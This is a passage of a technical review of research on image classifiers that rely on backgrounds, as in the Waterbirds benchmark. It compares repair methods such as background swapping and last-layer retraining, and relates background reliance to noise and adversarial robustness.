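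They therefore compute self-influence in a network that has learned the background but little about the object. They stop training after five epochs, since networks tend to learn the easier cue first. They also use a loss that gives more weight to images that are already easy for the network, which makes it rely on the background even more. On coloured digits with 0.5% counterexamples, these two changes raised the share of counterexamples among the top images from 32% to 92%. The new score did better in eight of nine such comparisons. The exception was a version of CIFAR-10 with 0.5% counterexamples, where the share fell from 63% to 38%.

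Jung and colleagues then select the 100 highest-scoring images of each class for each of three networks with different random starting parameters, and keep only the images that appear in all three selections. On CIFAR-10 with 1% counterexamples, these made up 25% of the selection from one network and 68% of the images common to all three. In Waterbirds, counterexamples made up 64% of the final selection, compared with 5% of the training set. Selecting 100 images per class limits this figure, because the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

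To repair an already trained network, they train all its layers a little further on the selected images, mixed with random images from the rest of the training set. The loss is

loss = (average loss on selected images) + λ · (average loss on random other images).

The second term keeps the network from forgetting what it learned from the ordinary pictures. On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6% without any group labels. When it started from a network that another technique had already made less dependent on the background, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.7% to 89.7%. But when the data had no spurious cue, the extra training lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.0% to 73.6% on CIFAR-10. This is a reason to confirm that a network relies on the background before trying to repair it this way.

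### Confusing counterexamples with label errors

A method that uses a label-error detector to find counterexamples will also find mislabelled images, which should be removed, whereas counterexamples should be kept and perhaps given more weight. In Waterbirds, a meadowlark in a forest that was mislabelled as a waterbird would be included in the 64% as a correctly found counterexample.

If we add a sixth image to the example, a dog by the sea mislabeled "cat", it has the highest self-influence, at 0.434. The cat by the sea is next at 0.074, and the other four images have 0.038 each. Deleting the top image to clean the data removes the label error, but deleting the top two also removes the cat by the sea, which is the only counterexample, and this again lowers the score of a dog on grass to zero.

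Ranking images by loss has the same weakness. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) shows that counterexamples make up a larger share of the images above a loss threshold as that threshold rises, and uses such images to retrain the last layer. But wrong labels also cause high losses, as *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out.

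The influence on pictures with trusted labels is more informative, because it can be positive or negative. In the six-image example, the cat by the sea helps the network classify a dog on grass and has no effect on a dog by the sea. The mislabelled dog has no effect on a dog on grass and hurts the prediction for a dog by the sea. A score that covers both kinds of picture, as D3M's does, is therefore positive for the cat by the sea and negative for the mislabelled dog. If the trusted pictures were all dogs by the sea, the cat by the sea would score zero, and in a real network its score could easily be negative, so a filter would delete it.

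Qiao and colleagues gave wrong labels to up to 40% of the images that GSR reweights, while keeping the target set clean. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all the mislabelled counterexamples received weights near zero. But this was a mild test, because the images used to train the rest of the network kept their original labels.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, changed labels throughout the Waterbirds training set. AFR in the table below retrains the last layer with more weight on images that have a high loss. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours, and POTER is the researchers' own method. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

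| Method | No added errors | 10% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

The size of the groups helps explain why Group DRO and AFR collapse. At a 10% error rate, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird". Under the recorded labels, these images count as waterbirds on land, and they outnumber the roughly 50 real ones seven to one. A method that puts extra weight on this group, or on the high losses in it, therefore mostly trains the network to call landbirds waterbirds.

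POTER weights training images without using the loss. It compares the training images of each class with trusted validation counterexamples from the same class, using features from a pre-trained network. The comparison relies on optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement. This gives each training image a number fᵢ, which is high if extra weight on that image would make the training set less like the trusted images. The image's weight is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are. The network then trains once with these weights.

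A landbird in a forest mislabeled "waterbird" has the same kind of background as the trusted waterbirds on land, but it is the wrong kind of bird, so it is still far from them and gets a low weight. A typical waterbird on open water also gets a low weight. Without added label errors, the average waterbird on land got about 10 times its weight under equal weighting, and the average landbird on land got about 0.3 times its own.

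Jo and colleagues also tried mislabelling only the counterexamples. KNN-RAD fell from 88.1% when 10% of them were mislabelled to 7.5% when 60% were, presumably because most of a counterexample's nearest neighbours then had wrong labels too. POTER still reached 78.3%. However, it needs correctly labelled validation images from every group, and it isn't clear how well it would work if one group were missing.

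### Choosing images within a group

Even with correct labels, two training sets with the same number of counterexamples can produce quite different networks. Researchers have studied this mainly in work on choosing a small subset of a dataset to reduce the computation needed for training. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) shows that networks trained on different subsets can have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy.

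Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, choose images by the visual concepts they contain. A sparse autoencoder turns each image into a list of concept activations, which may stand for things like a beak, a branch or a person's hand. The method then builds a subset S one image at a time to maximize

F(S) = Σ_c log(1 + Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ[c]),

where xᵢ[c] is how strongly concept c is active in image i. The logarithm favours rare concepts. If each image containing a concept adds 1 to the inner sum, the first such image raises F by 0.69 and the thousandth by only 0.001. Another term gives an image credit for concepts in similar images, so that the method doesn't fill the subset with oddities.

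The method never sees the group labels, yet 18.8% of the images it chose for a 10% subset of Waterbirds were counterexamples, compared with 4.0% in a random subset. To find out whether this alone explained the improvement, Zhang and colleagues built other subsets with exactly the same number of images from each group. They also pasted the test birds onto four replacement backgrounds and counted how often the network got all four versions right:

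| How the 10% subset was chosen | Counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| By concepts | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |
| At random within each group | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Easiest images within each group | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Most difficult images within each group | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |

Matching the group proportions raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%, and choosing images by concept added another 4.9 points, so the proportions account for about 70% of the improvement. On replacement backgrounds, they account for an even larger share, 26.6 of 28.9 points. The choice of images within a group therefore seems to have helped mostly with something other than background reliance.

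Choosing the wrong images within the groups can still cancel the benefit of having more counterexamples. When the most difficult images were chosen, worst-group accuracy was no higher than for a random subset with less than a quarter as many counterexamples. This may be partly because mislabelled and ambiguous birds are probably common among the difficult images. Methods that use high loss or high self-influence to find counterexamples could have the same problem, since both measures favour difficult images.

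Choosing a subset by concepts also didn't improve on using all the data. The same network had a worst-group accuracy of 80.1% when trained on all of Waterbirds and 79.8% when trained on the best concept-based subset, which kept 70% of the images.

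## Training the model to ignore the background

Selecting or reweighting training images works only if some of them break the usual pairing of object and background. In the earlier example, the only training images are two dogs by the sea and two cats on grass, and a dog on grass scores zero. Reweighting these images doesn't help, because the object and background features still match in every image and so still get equal weights.

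Swapping the backgrounds helps. Moving one of the dogs to the grass and one of the cats to the sea changes the weights to 0.8 for the object and 0 for the background, so a dog on grass scores 0.8. Other methods leave the images unchanged and either change the loss function or edit the weights of a trained network.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Roder and Schweighofer designed AutoBackSwap to make such exchanges for a whole dataset. It has three steps:

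1. A small network, the detector, divides each picture into a 16 × 16 grid and predicts which cells contain part of the object.
2. An image generator fills the hole that the object leaves, which gives a complete background.
3. During training, the program resizes, moves and rotates each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

To train the detector for Waterbirds, one person marked the cells containing the bird in 287 pictures, which took a little over four hours. The method uses separate thresholds for cutting out birds and backgrounds, so that the bird cutouts include little water or forest and the background cutouts include no pieces of bird.

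Nobody has to label the backgrounds. The program picks one of the two classes at random and then uses the background of a random image from that class. Because 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, this puts each bird on water about half the time. Drawing from all the backgrounds at once would put birds on water only about a quarter of the time, but this barely changed the results, because the background still doesn't predict the bird.

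Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50 networks on the full Waterbirds training set, and again on the 4,555 images left after removing the counterexamples. They compared AutoBackSwap with several other methods, including Group DRO and AFR from the previous section. Among the others, strong augmentation blends pairs of training images and alters their colours, while CORAL makes the statistics of the network's internal features similar for both backgrounds. A 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg uses an exact outline of every bird and trains the network to give the correct label a high probability when the background is replaced and a low probability when the bird is replaced.

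| Method | Worst group, with counterexamples | Average, with counterexamples | Worst group, without | Average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Strong augmentation | 74.3% | 87.4% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 88.5% | 22.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 93.6% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
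| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Without counterexamples, only the two methods that use object masks did better than standard training. AutoBackSwap lost less than a point and beat the next-best method by 13.1 points. With a vision transformer, its lead was 44.3 points, although Roder and Schweighofer hadn't retuned any of the methods for that architecture.

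AutoBackSwap probably has an advantage on Waterbirds, because the test pictures are themselves cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds. In Spawrious, another benchmark, an image generator drew four breeds of dog directly in settings such as a beach or snow. On the six Spawrious tasks, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below that of Chang and colleagues' method to 6.5 points above it. It did no better than standard training on one task (88.9% against 89.1%), but raised worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 78.0% on another. The Waterbirds result without counterexamples also depended partly on them, because Roder and Schweighofer chose the settings for all the methods using the full dataset.

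The quality of the filled-in backgrounds matters surprisingly little. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Masks that are too tight do much more harm than masks that are too generous. When only cells completely covered by the bird counted as bird, accuracy dropped sharply, probably because beaks and legs stayed in the backgrounds instead of the cut-outs. It is therefore safer to count doubtful cells as bird.

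### Large models that never trained on Waterbirds

CLIP and Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose models mentioned earlier, had worst-group accuracies of 31.5% and 70.6% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer tested a third model, SAM3, which scored 38.0%. SAM3 outlines whatever a prompt names, so they prompted it with both labels and took the label with the larger outlined area as its answer.

Comparing accuracy across groups is more informative about whether a model relies on the background than worst-group accuracy alone. A model that labeled every image "landbird" would score zero on its worst group without using the background. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that a smaller version of CLIP recognized only 34.6% of landbirds on water, and that its two worst groups were the ones with mismatched backgrounds. A general bias toward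 one label would have lowered accuracy for one kind of bird on both backgrounds.

Qwen3-VL seems to use the background by default. The best evidence is that its performance dropped significantly when the prompt didn't tell it to ignore the background. The 70.6% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining errors also come from using the background.

The same models did much better on the Spawrious dogs. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%, and on three of the six tasks it beat every method trained for the task. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in the models' training data and to the weak link between breeds and settings. Photographs of waterbirds, by contrast, presumably tend to show water. So whether a large model relies on backgrounds depends on the labels. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

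### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the standard way, then replace this layer with one fitted to about 500 validation pictures, with equal numbers from each group. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, far more than there are pictures, so they add a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. They fit the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the results. This is the simpler method that matched GSR on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

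A new last layer can't create features, so the earlier layers must already have computed ones that identify the bird. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual pictures and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training pictures | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
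| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When tested on birds against a grey background, a network that had never seen a counterexample did almost as well as one trained on such pictures. Its problem was that it gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the votes in Alavi's model. Retraining the last layer reduces the background's contribution to that score.

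The network trained on pictures with grey backgrounds couldn't learn to associate water with waterbirds, yet it reached only 75.2% on the usual pictures. Removing backgrounds from the training images therefore doesn't teach a network to ignore them. Swapping backgrounds, so that each kind of bird appears on both, works much better.

These results explain why last-layer retraining fell to 15.1% in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, where neither the first stage nor the new last layer had counterexamples to learn from. When Kirichenko and colleagues withheld counterexamples from the first stage but fitted the last layer to balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. The network hardly needed counterexamples to learn its features, but it did need them to weight those features correctly.

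Most of those features probably came from pre-training on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. Without pre-training, last-layer retraining reached only 53.9%. With ImageNet features and no training on Waterbirds except for the last layer, it reached 88.7%. Pre-training mattered much less for hair colour in CelebA, a far larger dataset, where the method reached 85.0% without it.

A network can also fail to learn the object's features at all. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the network couldn't reliably classify cars and trucks even with a new last layer. When the digit matched in 99% of them, the network with a new last layer did almost as well as one trained without the digits.

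*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CLIP features adjusted to be insensitive to the background. It reports nearly the same robustness on Waterbirds with or without counterexamples in the training set, so swapping backgrounds isn't the only way to train without counterexamples.

### Penalizing reliance on marked pixels

If people can mark the background, training can also penalize the network for responding to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add such a penalty to the usual loss:

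loss = −Σₙ log p(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here A_nd is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, pₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and p(yₙ) is the probability of the correct class. The middle term is large if a small change to a marked pixel would change the probabilities a lot. The last term discourages large weights.

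With two classes, the derivative in the middle term is (1 − 2p) · ∂f/∂x_nd, where f is the "dog" score and p is the probability of "dog". The penalty therefore acts mainly on images the network classifies confidently, and vanishes when p is one half. In the example with four images, penalizing the background's weight strongly enough gives the same weights as swapping the backgrounds: 0.8 for the object and 0 for the background.

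Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 55% without the penalty and about 96% with the penalty applied to the marked squares, which matched a network trained on ordinary digits.

λ₁ is hard to choose using a validation set that contains the same cue, because a network that uses the cue would score better on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. Only some images need masks. On simple coloured patterns, masks for 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to change which rule the network learned, provided that every training batch included images with masks.

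The method also has a version for when nobody knows which pixels to mark. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains a second network to avoid relying on them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. But if the first network had relied on the object, the procedure would push the second away from it, so a person has to judge which network relies on the object.

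In a deep network, a pixel with a small gradient can still be important because of the saturation problem described earlier. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty by being insensitive to slight changes in the sea while still depending on whether the sea is present.

In 2021, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, put influence functions into the penalty:

λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · I_nd · G_nd)².

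G_nd is the gradient that Ross and colleagues penalize. I_nd measures how much changing the pixel in the training image would change the network's parameters. Its full form is H⁻¹∇ₓ∇θL, part of the formula that Koh and Liang derived for altering a training image. Shao and colleagues leave out the test gradient because the test images aren't available during training, and they replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. This replacement makes the penalty practical to compute (training on the digits takes 9 minutes, against 7 with the gradient penalty), but it removes the correction for curvature.

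They tested both penalties on photographs of horses and dogs, some with a source tag in the corner, and on pictures of healthy and diseased leaves. They scrambled either the region marked as irrelevant or the rest of the picture, and measured accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Pictures | Scrambled region | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs | Source tag | 71% | 81% | 84% |
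| Horses and dogs | Everything else | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves | Background | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves | Leaf | 70% | 54% | 51% |

The influence penalty worked on the leaf images, which are the closer match to the dog by the sea. The network had depended on the background, but after the repair it was more accurate with only the leaf intact than with only the background intact. The result for horses and dogs is less convincing. When everything except the tag region was scrambled, the repaired network was still right 76% of the time, slightly more often than before the repair, so it may still have been using the tag.

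In both experiments, the masks use −1 for the pixels that the network should use. Squaring removes the sign, so the printed formula would penalize the object as much as the background, and the code presumably differs from it.

A more recent comparison suggests that penalties of this kind improve the heat maps more than the network. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured square, a type of background matched to the label, or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the networks on pictures where the cue was random. Penalizing attribution outside the object, or pulling the map towards the object's mask, raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra pictures of the object alone raised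 accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

The extra pictures helped most against the square and against backgrounds that nearly always matched the label. They helped less against the tint, which colours the object too. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same test pictures they used to measure the gains, so all the gains are probably somewhat overstated. A network's maps are also poor evidence that the repair worked if the network was trained to produce good-looking maps.

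Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, also consider ordinary heat maps too unreliable to train against and optimize for robust explanations instead. They report 20% fewer misclassifications than with earlier methods.

### Editing the weights with a few corrected images

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, repair a trained network by editing one layer at a time. They start with a picture that contains the cue and a copy from which the cue has been removed. If W is the layer's weight matrix and k\* the features that enter the layer for the picture with the cue, the edit is

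W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

The vector Λ is chosen so that the layer's output for k\* comes close to its output for the cleaned copy. The matrix C summarizes the features that usually enter the layer. For any other features k, the output changes by Λ · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), which is small if k has little in common with k\*, so most other predictions should stay the same.

The method uses integrated gradients to choose which layer to edit, with the picture containing the cue as the baseline and the cleaned copy as the input. By completeness, the attributions within each layer add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. The method edits the layer where the attribution best aligns with the planned change, and repeats this until the model gives nearly the same output for both pictures or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

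The edit worked well on photographs of skin lesions where some benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them. Before the edit, the network was right on 87.5% of benign lesions with a patch and 61.5% of those without. After an edit based on ten cleaned pictures, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. The network had almost stopped using the patch, though it had not become better at recognizing lesions.

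On Waterbirds, using ten cleaned pictures raised worst-group accuracy only from 62.9% to 69.2% and left overall accuracy unchanged at 87.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on ten cleaned pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.1%. Yang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but background swapping and last-layer retraining achieve much better results. The gain may be small because lakes and forests vary too much for a few edits to cover, whereas coloured patches look much alike.

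### What people have to supply

The repairs need different kinds of human work. The accuracies below come from different networks, so only large differences mean much:

| Repair | Human input | Needs counterexamples | Worst group on Waterbirds, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap | Rough object masks for 287 images | No | 74.9% to 93.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for about 1,200 validation images, of which it uses about 500 | Yes | 74.9% to 92.9% |
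| Explanation penalties | Masks of irrelevant pixels for at least some training images | No | – |
| Attribution-guided editing | Ten images with the cue removed | No | 62.9% to 69.2% |

Group labels are quick to assign, but someone must already know that water is the cue. Removing the cue from a picture requires the same knowledge and some skill. Making an object mask only requires finding the bird, so background swapping can also remove background cues that nobody suspected. It can't remove a cue on the object itself, such as a collar that only the dogs wear.

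For common objects, software may soon do most of the masking. When Roder and Schweighofer prompted SAM3 with the word "dog", it missed the dog in fewer than 0.1% of the Spawrious pictures. They expect it to do worse on industrial or scientific images, where someone may still need to spend a few hours marking cells by hand.

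## Whether less background reliance makes a model robust to noisy images

A classifier that ignores the sea behind a dog should recognize the dog on any background, but it may not be more robust to noisy images. Although noise on the sea could no longer affect its prediction, the classifier would also lose the evidence the sea provides, which is most useful when the dog is hard to see.

### A calculation with two noisy cues

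Suppose a classifier gets one number from the object and one from the background, and answers "dog" if its score is positive. For a dog by the sea, each number is 1 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the score is the object number alone, the classifier is wrong when the noise is below −1, which happens 15.9% of the time. If the score is the average of the two numbers, its mean is still 1, but the noise partly cancels. The standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the error rate to 7.9%. For a dog indoors, the background number is −1 plus noise, so the average is centred on zero and the classifier that uses it is wrong half the time.

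Ignoring the background doubles the error rate on noisy pictures of dogs by the sea, but cuts it from 50% to 15.9% on noisy pictures of dogs indoors. Reducing a model's reliance on the background can therefore be the right choice even if it makes the model somewhat less robust to noise.

The table repeats the calculation for clearer and noisier pictures. The last column shows what share of pictures must have a background that matches the animal for averaging to make fewer errors overall.

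| Noise (standard deviation) | Errors, object alone | Errors, average of both, background matches | Errors, average of both, background doesn't match | Match rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 50% | 96% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 7.9% | 50% | 81% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 24.0% | 50% | 74% |

The background is worth using in a clear picture only if it is a very reliable cue. Even a mediocre cue is useful when the picture is poor, which is why context helps with the dark and blurred wildlife photographs mentioned at the start.

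The benefit of averaging depends on the noise in the two numbers being independent. If a disturbance shifted both numbers by the same amount, averaging would cancel none of it, and both classifiers would be wrong 15.9% of the time on dogs by the sea.

### Noise, attacks and ImageNet-C

The background gap measures robustness to changed backgrounds. Corruption robustness is a separate property, and so is robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the pixels that someone computes in order to make the network fail. The simplest way to compute one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

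x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Random noise is much less harmful than FGSM because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. For a linear score Σwᵢxᵢ, FGSM shifts the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, while random noise with standard deviation ε shifts it by a random amount with standard deviation ε·√(Σwᵢ²). With 10,000 pixels that each have a weight of 0.01, the FGSM shift is 100ε, while the standard deviation of the random shift is only ε. A network can therefore classify visibly grainy images correctly and still misclassify images altered by an attack too faint to see.

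The usual test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It contains copies of ImageNet's validation images with 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths. The noise group consists of Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of light in dim conditions) and impulse noise (which sets scattered pixels to extreme values). The other groups are blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as low contrast and heavy compression.

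All of these corruptions damage the object and the background together, so a dog photographed by the sea is still shown by the sea. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) point out in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that ImageNet-C therefore leaves spurious correlations intact. In terms of the calculation, ImageNet-C mostly measures errors when the background matches the object, which is where a classifier that uses the background does best, so a high score is no evidence that a network relies on the object.

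### What background augmentation did to noise robustness

Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, reduced background reliance and then measured all three kinds of robustness. They trained networks without labels to produce similar internal features for two altered copies of the same picture. They then used labels to train a single layer that turns those features into classes.

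Ryali and colleagues changed the backgrounds of some of the copies in one of three ways. The first two methods replaced the background with plain grey or with the background of another picture. The third, swapping, adds a picture with a different object on the same background, so that training corrects a network that relies on the background. Swapping works only for networks that also learn to push their representations of different pictures apart.

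They used three training methods: MoCo-v2, which does push different pictures apart, BYOL, which doesn't, and SwAV, which groups pictures into clusters. The table gives the background gap in points, and accuracy in percent on the four groups of corruptions and under an FGSM attack:

| Training | Background gap | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 10.0 | 30.3 | 27.1 | 40.1 | 45.9 | 7.8 |
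| MoCo-v2, grey backgrounds | 6.8 | 25.9 | 28.2 | 41.7 | 45.0 | 10.6 |
| MoCo-v2, swapped backgrounds | 4.4 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 42.3 | 44.2 | 13.1 |
| BYOL | 9.1 | 34.6 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 48.9 | 10.4 |
| BYOL, grey backgrounds | 5.3 | 28.3 | 32.4 | 47.7 | 49.7 | 13.2 |
| BYOL, random backgrounds | 4.4 | 30.2 | 33.0 | 47.3 | 49.4 | 13.4 |
| SwAV | 11.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 43.7 | 46.8 | 9.1 |
| SwAV, grey backgrounds | 9.3 | 32.6 | 33.0 | 46.2 | 48.6 | 10.1 |
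| SwAV, random backgrounds | 9.0 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 45.5 | 48.7 | 10.4 |

Accuracy rose in every case for blur, weather and the attack. For noise, it fell by 4 to 6 points in three of the six repaired networks and hardly changed in the other three. Ryali and colleagues conclude that background augmentation appears to reduce robustness to noise. They suggest that noise over the whole image makes it hard to tell the object from the background. This would reduce accuracy more in a network that has learned to treat the two differently than in one that has not.

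The effect is less consistent than their conclusion implies. They repeated the experiment with object masks from a better detector. Across both sets of masks, accuracy on noisy images fell in 8 of 12 comparisons, rose in 3 and stayed the same in 1. With the better masks, MoCo-v2 with swapped backgrounds gained 2.8 points on noisy images, while SwAV with random backgrounds lost 2.5. Both had gained 0.3 with the original masks, so changes of two or three points may come from the masks or from chance. Only BYOL lost accuracy on noisy images in all four of its comparisons, by 2.8 to 6.3 points.

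The loss of a second cue, as in the calculation, can't fully explain the results either. Swapping backgrounds cut MoCo-v2's background gap by 5.6 points without reducing its accuracy on noisy images. Random backgrounds cut BYOL's gap by 4.7 points, but its accuracy on noisy images fell by 4.4 points. I would not predict a network's tolerance of noise from the drop in its background gap.

A repaired network can do better on pictures with blur or weather effects, perhaps partly because it has become better at recognizing the object. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose by about one percentage point with all three training methods. The repairs did not raise accuracy in networks trained on labels in the usual way, so the gains on corrupted pictures may not carry over to them.

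Reducing background reliance lowered accuracy when the task was to recognize the background itself. When Ryali and colleagues trained a last layer to name scenes, the accuracy of MoCo-v2 fell from 28.7% to 25.8% with swapped backgrounds. BYOL with grey backgrounds fell the most, from 44.5% to 40.0%.

### Masking the background at test time

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, seems to have found the opposite, that removing the background makes a network more robust to noise. Borji used 1,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, including chairs, boats and sheep, each with a hand-drawn outline. He trained one ResNet-18 on the full photographs, another on the rectangle around the object, and a third on the object alone against a dark background. Each network used 700 photographs for training and 300 for testing.

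Borji then corrupted the test images with 14 corruption types from ImageNet-C and averaged the results. The network that saw only the object was the most accurate, and it did even better when Borji removed the corruption from the background. The average includes blur, snow and compression as well as noise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

The crucial difference is that Borji's third network gets a mask when it classifies a picture, made by a person who outlined the object in the clean version. The networks of Ryali and colleagues had to separate the object from the background in a noisy photograph without a mask. If that is the step that noise disrupts, the mask does it for Borji's network.

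The mask with the corruption wiped away has a further advantage, because the object fills only about 19% of the picture in these photographs and the mask removes the damage from the rest. In the two-cue calculation, if the background number is pure noise but the classifier still adds it to the object's number, the error rate is 24.0%. Setting the background number to zero lowers it to 15.9%. A network that already ignored the background would gain nothing from the mask.

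Some of the advantage was already present on clean pictures. The three networks classified 66.9%, 78% and 80.3% of these correctly, which put the one trained on objects alone 13 points ahead of the one trained on full photographs. The same problem affects another of Borji's experiments, which used 1,130 photographs from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and places. Cropping the photographs to the object made three ImageNet classifiers more accurate under every type of corruption, but it also raised their accuracy on the undamaged photographs by 20–30 points, because many of the scenes are cluttered with other things.

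Borji describes the results as an upper bound on how much masks can help, which seems right, because a system that had to find the object in a noisy picture would introduce errors that a hand-drawn outline doesn't contain. AutoBackSwap, the background-swapping method from the previous section, uses masks only in training, so its networks classify noisy test pictures without them.

### Adversarial training can increase background reliance

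Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial perturbations. At each step, it alters the training images to fool the current network, then trains the network on the altered images. Moayeri and colleagues found that this can make a network rely more on the background.

The two-cue example shows why. An attacker wants to lower the score of a dog by the sea and has a limited budget e for changing the two numbers. How much damage the attacker can do depends on how the budget works:

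| Limit on the attacker | Largest drop in score, object alone | Largest drop in score, average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Each number may change by up to e (ℓ∞) | e | e |
| The squared changes may add up to e² (ℓ2) | e | 0.71e |
| The changes may add up to e (ℓ1) | e | 0.50e |

If a classifier uses both the object and the background, an attacker under an ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit must split the budget between the two cues or leave one unchanged. The attacker can change both at full strength under an ℓ∞ limit, so the second cue offers no protection there.

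Moayeri and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with normally distributed data. The attacker can increase the size of any error by ε‖θ‖, where ε is the budget and ‖θ‖ is the largest change in the score per unit of budget. How ‖θ‖ depends on the weights θ is determined by the type of limit. If σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, the average size of an error is c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging gives

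adversarial loss = σ² + 2c₁σ·ε‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖².

Adversarial training thus adds a penalty on the weights. For an ℓ2 attacker, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, so two weights of one half give a smaller penalty than a single weight of 1. If the background correlates with the object, moving some weight from the object to the background raises σ² a little and lowers the penalty. In simulations with two true features and three spurious ones, the share of the squared weights on the spurious features grew with the attack budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, it grew only when the spurious features were on a larger scale than the true ones, so that a change of fixed size disturbed them less.

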